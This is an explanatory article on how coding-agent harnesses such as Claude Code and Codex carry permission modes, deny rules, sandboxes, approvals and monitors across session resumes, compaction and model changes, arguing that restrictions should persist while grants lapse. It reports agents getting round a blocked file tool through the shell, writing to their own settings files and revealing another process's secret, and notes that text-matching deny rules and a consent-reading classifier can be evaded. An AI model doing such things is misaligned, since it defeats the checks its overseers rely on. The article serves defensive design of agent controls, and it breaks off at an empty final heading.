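# Keeping an AI agent's safety constraints in force across pauses, moves and model changes

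## What constrains an agent and where each constraint is stored

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools to read files, run shell commands, edit code or query a database. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which both run in a developer's terminal. People limit what such an agent may do by starting it in a mode that forbids edits, listing commands it must never run, requiring approval for risky steps, confining its processes in a sandbox, having a second model check its actions, or telling it in the chat to be careful.

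The software keeps some of these limits in files, some in the memory of a running program, and some only as text in the conversation. The location hardly matters while the agent runs without a break, but when someone stops the agent overnight, moves it to another machine or switches it to a cheaper model, what happens to each limit depends on where it was kept.

### How an agent runs

The model produces only text. Ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, builds the model's input, runs the tools and saves the session. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent. The harness combines instructions, tool definitions and the user's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a tool such as `ls`. The harness runs the tool, adds the output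 to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It requests the contents of two files, then an edit and a second test run, which passes. It then writes a closing message with no further requests, and the loop ends.

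Codex resends the whole conversation with every request. Bolin explains that this keeps requests stateless, so the server needs no record of earlier ones. Any limits the model is to take into account must therefore be in the text that the harness sends, unless the model learned them in training.

A tool call is only a proposal, and the harness can refuse it. In that case, Anthropic notes, the model receives a rejection message in place of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Claude Code checks each call in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out for developers who build on it:

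1. Hooks, which are scripts that the developer attaches to tool calls.
2. Deny rules.
3. Ask rules, which force a question.
4. The permission mode.
5. Allow rules.
6. A callback function that passes the remaining cases to the developer's own code or to a person.

A matching deny rule blocks the call even if a hook has approved it. It also overrides any allow rule, however specific. If `aws *` is on the deny list, an allow rule for `aws s3 ls` has no effect.

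### The kinds of control state

*Control state* is everything that currently determines what an agent may do, must ask about or must not do. It includes *restrictions*, which forbid an action or require the agent to ask first, and *grants*, which allow an action.

A *permission mode* sets which actions run without prompting the user for a whole session. Claude Code has six. Anthropic explains that in Manual mode, the harness prompts the user before most edits, shell commands and network requests. In plan mode, the model explores and writes a plan without changing the source files. The bypass mode removes nearly all prompts. A key press switches the mode mid-session, so the running process keeps the current mode in memory, and Claude Code also saves it with the session. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the saved session as a plain text file in the user's home folder, to which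 the harness adds each message, tool call and result.

Allow, ask and deny rules are stored in settings files. Anthropic lists four such files for Claude Code: a user's own, one shared by a project team, a personal one for that project, and one that an organisation installs on its employees' machines. If the organisation's file and another file set the same single value, the organisation's takes precedence. Lists of rules are combined, so any file can add a prohibition but none can remove another file's. A running session holds only a copy of these settings, and Claude Code watches the files and updates that copy after most edits.

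If a developer passes the same deny rule with the `--settings` flag, it overrides every settings file except the organisation's, but it lasts for only one session. Claude Code doesn't save it to a settings file, so the only record afterwards may be the developer's shell history. One launch flag, which turns off permission checks, lasts longer. Anthropic documents that the checks stay off when a supervising process restarts a background session launched with that flag.

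Approvals are stored in several places. In Claude Code, "Yes" covers one call. Anthropic says that "Yes, and don't ask again" on a shell command usually writes an allow rule to the personal settings file, where it applies to every later session in that repository, while a session-wide approval for file edits expires with the session. If another service collects the approval, such as a company's deployment system, the record may be on that service's server, in which case the agent's files don't show whether anyone has used the approval.

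A *sandbox* restricts what a process can access, whatever command started it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox from the approval policy, which sets when Codex must stop and ask. By default, the sandbox blocks network access and allows writes only in the current workspace. The operating system enforces these limits through Seatbelt on macOS and through bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. The user's choice of sandbox is set in a flag or a configuration file, but the restriction itself exists only in the operating system, around the processes that the harness starts. A new machine therefore has no sandbox until the harness sets one up.

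Bolin writes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from outside servers must enforce their own restrictions. Bolin also notes that Codex describes the sandbox to the model in a message and appends a new message when the settings change. The restriction therefore exists both as enforcement and as a description, and if a harness restores only one of them, the model will have incorrect information about its own limits.

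A *monitor* is a second model or service that reviews actions before they run. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (Claude Sonnet 5 by default) blocks actions such as production deployments, force pushes and mass deletion in cloud storage. The classifier's default rules come with Claude Code, and in many sessions the review runs on a server. This monitor is unavailable if the session's main model is an older one, such as Opus 4.5, that does not support auto mode. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off remotely.

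Much of what people ask of agents is saved in none of these stores. When a user types "don't push", the harness only adds the sentence to the conversation. Such a *conversation-carried rule* works only while the harness keeps including it in the model's input, and a later summary of the conversation may leave it out. Instructions in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project notes, are stored more reliably because Claude Code loads the file at every session, but they are no more strongly enforced. Anthropic states that both kinds of instruction influence what the model attempts but don't change what the harness allows.

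Trained refusals are stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. No harness can save or restore them, so switching models replaces them with the new model's refusals. Refusals can also vary with the harness, even when the model stays the same. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, connected Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, and asked it to read a secret belonging to another process. It printed the secret in all five runs under Codex CLI and in four of five under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI it masked the secret every time, although no check in that harness required this. In a related test of network access, Li and colleagues suspect that differences in system prompts and tool descriptions affected the model's behaviour, but they did not test these separately.

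### What it takes to enforce a rule

Whether a constraint can outlast an interruption depends on where it is stored, but it also needs a mechanism that enforces it. The usual test for such mechanisms dates from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances might share one computer. The panel worried mainly about a malicious user programming a way around the controls, and it saw little chance of securing a system by adding protection after it was built.

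The test applies to the *reference monitor*, the mechanism that checks every access a program makes to a resource. Li and colleagues give three criteria. The monitor must be non-bypassable, so that every relevant access goes through the check; tamper-proof, so that whatever it governs cannot modify it; and verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct.

An instruction typed into a chat, such as "ask before deleting anything", has three weaknesses that better wording does not fix. It is bypassable, because the model may fail to follow it and no other check would then catch the deletion. It is not tamper-proof, because it shares the model's input with the web pages, files and tool outputs it is supposed to govern, and hostile text in them can override it. It cannot be verified, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can inspect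 well enough to prove anything about it.

Moving the check out of the model is necessary, but some outside checks also have weaknesses. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the workspace, but the model used the shell to write the file in all five runs, in four of them after the tool had blocked it. Deny rules on shell commands can also be bypassed because they match the text of a command. Anthropic warns that a rule against `git push` misses `git -C . push`, and recommends a sandbox where the restriction has to hold. With permission prompts off, all three agents could also write to their own settings files, though Li and colleagues did not test whether the products then adopted the change. The two monitors they examined both receive text that the agent wrote.

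These tests are part of a larger survey in which Li and colleagues look for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 carry over with essentially the same meaning, and 65 are missing, most of them protections. However, 84 of the verdicts are based only on documentation and design.

Claude Code's auto mode enforces chat instructions somewhat more strongly than the prompt alone, because a second model, the classifier, also checks them. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats the message as a reason to block pushes, even when the working model judges that a condition for lifting the ban has been met. But the classifier finds the rule by rereading the conversation at each check, so the protection is lost if the message is no longer there. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

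### Transitions and their four outcomes

A *transition* is any event after which the harness must carry control state over or rebuild it. Resuming a saved session is the commonest. The others are recovery from a crash, rollback to an earlier saved state, *compaction* (replacing older conversation with a summary so that it fits the model's input limit), a move to another machine and a change of model. Each constraint then comes out in one of four ways, and Claude Code shows all four when a user resumes a session, as Anthropic documents it:

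- *Carried over*: the harness saved the value and puts it back. A user who types `claude --continue` in a terminal gets the session's old permission mode, with some exceptions.
- *Read afresh*: the harness goes back to the original source and takes what it finds there now. Claude Code rereads its standard settings files at launch. If a colleague deleted a deny rule from the project file in the meantime, the resumed session runs without it.
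- *Rebuilt from a default*: the harness ignores the old value and uses what a new session would get. This happens to most modes when the user picks the session from a list. Recent versions start new terminal sessions in auto mode unless a setting or flag chooses otherwise, so someone who had switched to Manual by hand may come back to a session that no longer asks.
- *Lost*: nothing puts the value back. Rules passed with `--settings` are gone unless the user passes them again, and so is access to directories added with `--add-dir`.

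The loss or rebuilding of a restriction is easy to miss. If a grant disappears, somebody notices because the agent asks again or reports a refusal. A restriction is visible only when a call triggers it. Once it is gone, the forbidden call succeeds and returns an ordinary result, the model carries on, and the conversation still contains the old messages about planning first. An agent can also work for hours without attempting the forbidden action, so an uneventful session is weak evidence that the restriction is in force. When the default equals the old value, even inspecting the setting cannot show whether the harness rebuilt the constraint or carried it over.

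A model's cautious behavior can also hide a missing check in the software. Li and colleagues found that several ways of writing a file in these agents silently overwrite an edit that someone else has just made. When a real model ran the agent, the other person's edit survived in all 99 valid runs, because the model reread the file or only appended to it. An observer of those runs would have wrongly concluded that the software prevents such overwrites.

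### An example with six constraints

Suppose a coding agent is preparing a release for a company in read-only planning mode. A deny rule blocks its access to the production database. Someone has approved the deployment of version 12, but the agent has not yet used that approval. Early in the chat, the developer told it to ask before deleting anything. The company forbids the bypass mode on all its machines, and a monitor that works only with certain models reviews the agent's actions.

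| Constraint | Type | Where it is stored | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only planning mode | Restriction | Memory of the running process, with a copy in the session file | Harness |
| Deny rule on the production database | Restriction | Project settings file | Harness |
| Unused approval to deploy version 12 | Grant, for one use | Session record, or the server of the service that issued it | Harness or that service |
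| "Ask before deleting anything" | Restriction, conversation-carried | The model's input, with a copy in the session file | No code; the model has to comply |
| Organisation-wide limit on modes | Restriction | Organisation's settings, on the machine or delivered from a server | Harness |
| Monitor | Restriction | A second model or service, available only with certain main models | Harness, acting on the monitor's verdict |

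Some of the six constraints depend on others. Claude Code's harness blocks edits during planning except in interactive terminal sessions where the bypass mode is available, so the company's ban on that mode also keeps the planning restriction in force. The company's settings can also weaken a constraint. Anthropic gives an example of an organisation file that turns off the bypass mode and also makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from user and project files. Under such a file, the deny rule on the production database would stop working until an administrator copied it into the organisation's settings.

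The longest chain starts when someone switches the agent to a model that the monitor does not support. Auto mode becomes unavailable, which changes the prompt that asks the developer to approve the finished plan. According to Anthropic, the option that would have started auto mode now reads "Yes, auto-accept edits". If the developer chooses it, Claude Code runs `rm` on most files inside the working directory without asking. The developer's remark in the chat is then the only one of the six constraints that still covers deleting those files.

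## Deciding which constraints to restore, re-read or ask for again

For each of the release agent's six constraints, whoever builds the harness has to choose whether a restart restores the saved value, re-reads it from its source or asks a person again. The same choice won't work for all six. Restoring every saved value may revive a deployment approval that someone has already used, and starting from defaults ends read-only planning.

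### Four questions about each constraint

Four questions settle most cases:

1. Who set the constraint?
2. How long did that person intend it to last?
3. What did it depend on?
4. Which error is worse, wrongly keeping it or wrongly dropping it?

A harness should treat an organisation's rule differently from a mode that a developer chose by hand, because their authoritative copies are in different places. OpenAI (2026) describes how administrators set requirements for Codex that users cannot override, such as limiting the sandbox to read-only access or writes in the workspace. The harness should re-read such a requirement from the administrators' file, since the copy in the saved session may be out of date. The developer's choice of mode has no source outside the session, so the harness has to save it.

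The agent has no authority to grant permissions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own prose, so that this prose cannot influence its decision about whether the user consented. Saved records also need to keep what the user said separate from what the agent wrote, or an agent's note saying "deployment approved" could later be mistaken for the user's approval.

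How long an approval or restriction lasts is often harder to establish. Codex users can approve an action once, or approve that type of action for the session. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, an approval typed into the chat covers only the destructive action it names, unless the user makes it a standing approval. "For the session" is ambiguous after a pause, because designers disagree about whether a resumed conversation is the same session. If the record doesn't settle the duration, it is safer to assume the shortest one it allows for an approval and the longest for a restriction.

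Dependencies are easy to overlook because nobody writes them down. An approval to deploy version 12 depends on version 12 still being the build the approver examined. An allow rule can depend on the permission mode. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one covering every `python` command, and restores them when the user leaves. Anthropic explains that many users wrote such rules for convenience while approving actions by hand, and that in auto mode the rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in effect. A harness can check only the dependencies it has recorded, so it should save the build's hash, for example, with the approval.

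Two complaints from users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, illustrate the last question. In Cursor's Ask mode, the agent answers questions without changing files. One user reported in *Remember Chat Mode (Ask/Agent) for the Existing Chat Records* that closing and reopening a 2025 version of the editor switched existing chats from Ask mode to Agent mode, and that Cursor then changed files unexpectedly a few times. Another user reported the opposite problem in *Cursor cli*, a 2026 thread. A conversation resumed from the command line stayed in Ask mode, and the agent refused to write the answer to 1+1 into a file. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and suggested starting a new session. These two reports don't show how common either problem is, but the first user had files changed without consent, while the second lost some time.

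| | Wrongly kept | Wrongly dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The agent refuses permitted work, and the user notices | The agent does something forbidden, possibly without anyone noticing |
| Grant | The agent acts on consent that no longer holds | The agent asks again |

Too much restriction can sometimes do more harm than too little. An unattended agent that has lost a grant may wait all night for an answer. A ban on deletion that should have ended can stop an agent from clearing a full disk during an outage. The table gives a default for constraints the builder knows nothing more about.

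### Restrictions persist and grants lapse

That default follows from the principle of *fail-safe defaults*, which security engineers have used since 1975. A system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it, because somebody soon complains about a mistaken refusal, while mistaken access, like a lost restriction, can go unnoticed.

In a system built entirely on permissions, losing a record can only reduce what a program may do. But some coding agent modes allow most actions and use deny rules for the exceptions, so losing a deny rule expands what the agent may do. To be safe in both cases, the harness has to treat a missing permission as never granted, and keep a restriction in force until someone with the authority to lift it does so.

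However, a harness cannot keep a restriction it has no record of, so restrictions need durable storage. The harness also needs a way to detect a missing or damaged record, such as a checksum. If it cannot establish what the restrictions were, it should *fail closed*, meaning it refuses or asks. Grants can safely stay in memory and disappear when the process ends.

A companion principle, *complete mediation*, requires a system to check every access, including during start-up and recovery, and not to rely automatically on remembered results of earlier checks. A saved approval is one such result. It records that a person said yes under the conditions at the time, so the harness has to confirm that those conditions still hold before using it.

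### The intersection rule

The same idea can take the form of a rule about sets of actions:

- *S* is the set that the saved state permits, after the harness has removed every grant that has expired or whose conditions no longer hold.
- *P* is the set that current policy permits.
- *E* is the set for which the new environment can enforce the required checks. If an action needs a monitor's review and no monitor is available, the action is outside *E*.

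After the transition, the agent may perform only the actions that are in all three sets:

*S* ∩ *P* ∩ *E*

Only a new act by an authorised person widens this set. If a developer approves an additional set of actions *G*, the agent may perform the actions in (*S* ∪ *G*) ∩ *P* ∩ *E*, so the developer's approval cannot override company policy or make up for a missing sandbox.

Linux enforces a strict version of the rule. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026) describes a kernel feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files and the network. Each new set of rules is layered on top of the process's existing ones. The kernel allows an access only if at least one rule in every layer permits it, so a process can add constraints but never remove them. Landlock has no equivalent of *G*. An agent needs one, because otherwise a session that began in read-only planning could never start the work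 it had planned.

Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, also uses intersections, but in a way that would be unsafe to copy here. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, when a user temporarily takes on a role, the resulting permissions are the intersection of the role's policy and an optional policy for that session. In one example, the role can read, write and delete objects in a storage bucket, but the session cannot delete them because its policy leaves out deletion. AWS ignores the caller's previous permissions, so taking on a role can widen what the caller may do. A harness that did the same at a transition would use *P* and leave out *S*.

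*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific agents that recomputes the prompt, the available tools and the run's contract on resume, so that the run follows current rules rather than those in force when it was interrupted. This is the right way to handle an organisation's policy, but a restriction that a person added only to the interrupted run would need its own record to survive.

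When an agent moves more than once, the harness can lose track of what the developer originally allowed. Suppose an agent moves to a machine without a network sandbox, where the harness withholds network commands, and later moves back. If the harness saved the reduced set as the new *S*, the commands stay forbidden even though the developer once allowed them. If the commands return automatically, the set has widened without anyone approving it. A harness that stores *S*, *P* and *E* separately can show the developer which commands the move removed and ask once whether to restore them.

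### The six constraints after a weekend

Suppose the developer stops the release agent on Friday and resumes it on Monday with a cheaper model, which the monitor does not support. Over the weekend, a colleague rebuilds version 12 with a late fix.

| Constraint | Where it enters the rule | What the harness should do on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only planning mode | *S* | Restore it until the developer approves a plan or changes the mode |
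| Deny rule on the production database | *P* | Re-read the project file, and ask if the rule has disappeared |
| Unused approval to deploy version 12 | A grant in *S* | Drop it, because the build has changed, and ask again before deployment |
| "Ask before deleting anything" | *S*, with no enforcement in *E* | Restore the exact words and add a rule that forces a question before deletion commands |
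| Organisation-wide limit on modes | *P* | Re-read it from the organisation's settings |
| Monitor | *E* | Refer the actions it would have reviewed to the developer |

On Monday morning the agent can therefore read files and work on its plan, but it cannot edit code, query the production database or deploy. Its shell commands go to the developer for approval.

The deletion instruction fits the intersection rule least well. A permission rule on `rm` would catch the most common deletions but miss a script that deletes files by other means. Applied strictly, the intersection rule would remove the agent's shell access until a sandbox made the files read-only. A team that cannot work without the shell has to accept the remaining risk, and should do so knowingly.

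Claude Code already fails closed in some cases where its monitor is missing. According to Anthropic's documentation, a new session that should start in auto mode starts in Manual mode if auto mode is unavailable. The harness also denies any action for which the review server returns no verdict. The exception is the plan-approval prompt, which offers automatic edits when auto mode is missing. Under the intersection rule, it would offer only approval of each edit by hand. A person can authorise only what the prompt makes clear, so even though the developer makes a fresh choice there, a label about accepting edits is poor evidence of consent to unprompted deletions.

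### Duties, unranked modes and deliberate changes

Some constraints require an agent or its harness to do something. For example, OpenAI configures Codex to export logs of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions, which its security team uses to investigate alerts. If a resumed agent has lost its connection to the logging service, it may still perform exactly the same actions as before, so comparing its permitted actions before and after the pause will not reveal the loss.

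A builder can often turn such a duty into a restriction. If the harness refuses to deploy until the logging service confirms an entry, an unlogged deployment is outside the permitted set and the rule applies again. This does not work for a duty that isn't tied to another action the harness could block, such as telling the on-call engineer when tests have been failing for an hour, because an agent that does nothing obeys every restriction but still neglects the duty. The harness has to store that duty as a task and check after the transition that the task is running. Claude Code, for example, restores unexpired scheduled tasks when a user resumes a session, but Anthropic notes that background monitoring tasks are not restored.

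Permission modes have no single order from strict to permissive. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, which denies every call that would otherwise prompt the user, is stricter than auto mode for a push to the repository's main branch, since auto mode normally allows the push. But if the user has an allow rule for all `python` commands, `dontAsk` runs a Python script without review, while auto mode suspends the rule and sends the script to the classifier. Plan mode is not always the strictest either, because in interactive terminal sessions where bypass mode is available, shell commands run during planning, with a few exceptions, without a prompt or a classifier check.

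If the saved session and current policy specify different modes, the harness therefore cannot just pick the stricter one. It can compare them action by action, denying an action if either mode denies it, otherwise asking the user if either mode requires approval, and allowing it only if both modes do. Claude Code runs in one mode at a time, so its users can only approximate this by choosing a mode and adding deny or ask rules.

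People also loosen rules on purpose while an agent is stopped. If the developer removes a deny rule from the project file on Saturday, an authorised person has lifted that restriction, and the resumed agent should no longer be bound by it. The harness should therefore not include copies of file-based rules in *S*, where a deleted rule would stay in force, though it can keep a copy for comparison. It also needs to check who made the change, since Li and colleagues found that agents running without permission prompts can write to their own settings files. A reviewed commit in version control would be good evidence that a person approved the change.

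The right choice is less clear when the old restriction and the new permission are in different places. Suppose the developer typed "don't push" on Friday and added an allow rule for `git push` on Sunday. In auto mode the push would probably go ahead. The classifier would block it, but Anthropic says a matching allow rule usually settles an action before it reaches the classifier. The intersection rule would block the push. The developer could have wanted either result, and the harness can find out which only by asking.

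### The dispute over restoring grants

Designers disagree about how much of a user's trust in a session should carry over when it resumes. In *Dive into Claude Code*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed the product's source code as of spring 2026 and found that Claude Code kept session-wide permissions only in memory. When a user resumed a session or forked it (started a second line of work from the same saved state), the harness rebuilt permissions from launch flags and settings files and prompted the user about anything these did not cover.

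Liu and colleagues, writing from outside the company, explain this as a deliberate choice to treat each session as a separate domain of trust. An approval that made sense on Friday may be wrong on Monday if the branch, the data or the task has changed. Users have to answer some questions twice, but every approval in force was given in the current session.

One reason to restore a session's settings is that a reset can also remove a restriction, as it did for the Cursor user whose chats left Ask mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), resuming a session from a terminal never restores bypass mode, which the user has to enable again at launch, but does restore plan mode unless the user forks the session. Claude Code therefore follows the asymmetric rule at these two extremes. Other modes that skip some prompts can come back without a fresh decision from the user.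 That is defensible if the user chose the mode for the whole conversation and is continuing the same task on the same machine, but harder to defend after a month or a change of task.

Much of the disagreement disappears once a harness stores approvals separately from modes. A mode mixes restrictions with grants, so restoring or resetting the whole mode will be wrong for one of them. An approval for a particular action is purely a grant, and Liu and colleagues' argument is strong in that case.

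Asking users again for lapsed permissions has a drawback beyond inconvenience, because people pay less attention the more often software asks them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article, but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. If users responded to renewal requests as they do to other permission prompts, asking again about 100 lapsed grants would restore about 97 of them.

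These are Anthropic's own figures, published in support of its decision to replace most prompts with a classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that the approval rate would also be high if most requests were harmless. The comparison with plans is loose because the 39% does not measure how many plans users considered unsafe. The option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", which people also choose when they simply want a change.

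Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more direct evidence. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may refuse more often when they care about the code. The decline over a session is still a reason against adding more routine questions.

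The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so referring an action to a person is not necessarily the stricter check. But in earlier tests on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses its researchers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something in the conversation for consent, such as an earlier approval of a similar action. A harness that drops all its stored grants on resume still restores the conversation in which the user gave them, so a monitor that reads the conversation may treat those approvals as current.

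A builder can limit both problems by asking fewer and better questions. The harness can keep a narrow grant, such as permission to run an unchanged test command, if it has checked the grant's conditions and the user meant the grant to outlast the pause. On resume, it can show the other grants in one list, marking which have lapsed and what has changed since the user made them. These studies did not test whether people would read such a list as carefully as they seem to read plans. For an irreversible step, such as deploying version 12, the harness should ask separately, immediately before the action, and name the exact build.

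## Resuming a saved session

When the developer returns to the release agent on Monday, Friday's process no longer exists. The harness starts a new one and takes five steps: it finds the saved conversation, rebuilds the model's input, loads settings, chooses a permission mode, and reconnects tools and scheduled work. A constraint can be lost at any step. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* describes the rules for Claude Code, as of November 2026, in unusual detail.

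### Finding the session

By default, Claude Code deletes a session's transcript file after 30 days. A rule that someone typed only into the chat disappears with it.

`claude --continue` opens the most recent session in the current directory, skipping any that a script ran with `claude -p`, the non-interactive form of the command. `claude -p --continue` includes those sessions. If a developer and a nightly script both continue the last session in the same folder, they may get different conversations with different rules, so a script should specify the ID of the session it needs to resume.

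Searching by ID is also the strictest way to find a session. If the session isn't in the current project and two other projects each have a copy, Claude Code reports that it found no conversation instead of choosing one. When two sessions share a name, `claude --resume <name>` opens the session picker, a list to choose from. A session opened from the picker can start in a different permission mode from one opened directly.

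If the session is still running in the background, Claude Code connects the terminal to the live process, which stays in its current mode. If the user adds a flag that configures the session, such as `--permission-mode` or `--settings`, Claude Code refuses to open it and exits with an error. To apply the flag, the user has to stop the session first or resume a copy. OpenAI's *codex-rs*, a change to the server that manages Codex conversations, instead makes the server always rejoin the running conversation and only warn if the requested settings don't match. A user who asked for a stricter sandbox and missed the warning would be working in the looser one.

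Claude Code lets two terminals resume the same session. Both processes then write to one transcript, each with its own permission mode, and whoever resumes the session next gets messages from both, interleaved.

### Rebuilding the model's input

The harness reloads the messages, tool calls and results. If it has summarised part of the conversation, it loads the summary in place of the original messages. The model's earlier reasoning may also be missing. Anthropic notes in its November 2026 changelog that Claude Code can now drop this reasoning when a user resumes a conversation begun in version 2.1.286 or earlier. After resuming, a model that had worked out why it should leave a file alone may have only the conclusion it wrote down.

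The system prompt, the block of instructions that the harness places before the conversation, behaves less predictably. Users can add to it with the `--append-system-prompt` launch flag. According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, Claude Code builds this prompt on the conversation's first request, records it, and reuses the recorded text until it compacts the conversation.

Suppose the developer launched the agent on Friday with a flag that adds the rule "Never edit the billing module" and resumes the session on Monday without that flag. The rule is still in the model's input, so nothing seems wrong at first. When the conversation grows long enough for compaction, Claude Code builds a new prompt from Monday's flags and the rule disappears, perhaps hours after the resume and in the middle of a task.

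When someone resumes a session with a flag that adds a rule, Claude Code accepts the flag, but the model doesn't receive the new text until compaction, which may never happen in a short session. Until then, the rule fails open, meaning the agent proceeds without it. Typing the rule into the chat includes it in the next request.

The `--system-prompt-snapshot off` flag makes Claude Code rebuild the system prompt for every request. A new rule then takes effect immediately, but a rule that the user forgets to pass again when resuming is dropped just as quickly. Before version 2.1.265, using any of the system-prompt flags turned off prompt recording by default, so a rule passed only at the start of a session could still apply after resuming in one version but not in another.

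If the billing module really is off limits, the developer needs a deny rule in a settings file.

### Settings and launch flags

Anthropic says the user has to pass the launch flags `--mcp-config`, `--plugin-dir` and `--fallback-model` again, as well as `--settings` and `--add-dir`. Whether forgetting a flag is dangerous depends on what the user had passed with it.

| Set at launch | What happens on resume | How it fails | More durable choice |
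|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rule in `--settings` | Claude Code doesn't restore it | Open | A settings file |
| Allow rule in `--settings` | Claude Code doesn't restore it | Closed: the agent asks again or the harness refuses | A settings file, if the permission should last |
| Extra folder from `--add-dir` | The agent loses its access | Closed | The `permissions.additionalDirectories` setting |
| Tool server from `--mcp-config` | The server's tools are missing | Closed, unless the server performed a check | Saved server configuration |
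| Plugin from `--plugin-dir` | The plugin doesn't load | Open if it contained a hook that blocks actions | An installed plugin |
| Backup model from `--fallback-model` | Claude Code uses the backup in the settings, if there is one | Usually closed: work may stop when the main model is unavailable | The `fallbackModel` setting |
| Custom agent whose definition is missing | The session continues with the default tools | Open, with a warning | A definition that stays available, and a check before launch |
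| Spending cap from `--max-budget-usd` | Earlier spending doesn't count towards the cap | Open across repeated runs | A total kept outside the session |

Neither Anthropic's list nor its account of what a resumed session restores includes `--disallowedTools`, which sets deny rules for one launch. The safest assumption is that those rules lapse when the session resumes.

The custom agent is the most serious case in the table after the deny rule. A custom agent definition gives a session a role, a model and its own set of tools. A team might define a reviewer that can read files but has no tool for editing them. When a user resumes a session that began as this reviewer, Claude Code looks for the definition in the session's original directory and then in the current one. If a colleague has since renamed the file, Claude Code warns the user and continues with the default tools, which include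 tools for editing files.

The search also skips the original directory unless the user has marked it as trusted. That check protects people from definitions in unfamiliar code, but here it can remove a restriction. The permission mode and deny rules still apply to the default tools, so the reviewer doesn't get unlimited access. But nobody may see the warning in an unattended run, and a harness that can't find the list of permitted tools should stop and ask.

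Budget limits fail more gradually, over repeated resumes. Anthropic documents that the dollar cap on a non-interactive run excludes spending restored from earlier runs. A script that resumes the same conversation five times with a $5 cap each time can therefore spend about $25, or slightly more if runs overshoot the cap. If the user has set the agent a goal, the goal carries over, but its turn count, timer and starting point for counting tokens reset.

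### Choosing a permission mode

The mode in which a session resumes depends on the route the user takes back to it. These are Anthropic's rules for three modes in which a session might have ended:

| Route | Ended in plan mode | Ended in Manual mode | Ended in bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from a terminal: `--continue`, or `--resume` with an ID or unique name | Plan | Manual, unless a default mode from a settings file takes effect | A new session's mode |
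| Session picker at launch | Plan | A new session's mode | A new session's mode |
| Non-interactive: `claude -p` with `--resume` or `--continue` | Plan under certain conditions, otherwise a new run's mode | A new run's mode | A new run's mode |
| `/resume` from inside another session | Plan, unless the conversation was already open in this process | The current session's mode | The current session's mode |

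The direct route also restores the remaining modes, though it restores auto mode only if the account still qualifies for it. On that route, passing `--permission-mode` overrides the saved mode. If the user forks the session with `--fork-session`, Claude Code does not restore plan mode on the direct, picker or non-interactive routes.

A resumed non-interactive run returns to plan mode only if someone can approve the finished plan. The caller has to name a tool that handles permission prompts, using `--permission-prompt-tool`. Plan mode isn't restored if the caller sets a mode by flag, turns prompts off, or starts the run through a channel, which feeds outside notifications into a session. Versions before 2.1.246 didn't restore plan mode in non-interactive runs.

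The condition is a sensible way to keep a run from waiting forever for approval, but it fails open. If a nightly job resumes the release agent with no approver, the agent leaves read-only planning and starts in whatever mode the job's settings give a new run. It would be safer for the job to write its plan and stop. A team can request planning explicitly by adding `--permission-mode plan` to the command.

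A deny rule can have the same effect. The model leaves plan mode by calling a tool named `ExitPlanMode`, which presents the plan to the user. An administrator might deny that tool to keep agents in plan mode. Claude Code then can't present a plan, so it doesn't restore plan mode on resume. The deny rule therefore releases the agent from plan mode, which is the stronger restriction.

Manual mode is less protected than plan mode when a session resumes, although people also choose it to restrict the agent. For example, a developer's settings file might set the default mode to `acceptEdits`, which approves file edits automatically. On Friday the developer switches to Manual for delicate work. When they run `claude --continue` on Monday, the session resumes with automatic edits, because the default in the file takes precedence over the saved choice.

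When a user types `/resume` inside a session, the other conversation takes on the current mode. If the user is working in bypass mode, a conversation that had been in Manual will now run in bypass mode too. Planning conversations are again the exception, unless they were already open earlier in the same run of Claude Code, in which case they also continue in the current mode. If a developer leaves a planning conversation to fix something in another one, allows edits there, and then returns, edits are still allowed.

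### Reconnecting tools and unfinished work

Tools from outside servers need a new connection when a session resumes. According to Anthropic, in a non-interactive run with `--mcp-config`, Claude Code waits up to 30 seconds by default for the servers to connect before the model's first turn. Such a wait matters when a server performs a check, such as collecting approvals, because otherwise the agent could act before the check is available. If a server hasn't connected by the time limit, the harness should refuse the actions that need it.

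When Claude Code resumes a session, it doesn't rerun a tool call that was in progress when the old process ended. The transcript notes which background commands and subagents (helper agents that the main agent started) didn't finish, but the model reads these notes only when the user sends the next prompt. Claude Code does restore scheduled tasks that haven't expired.

### Tests on three products

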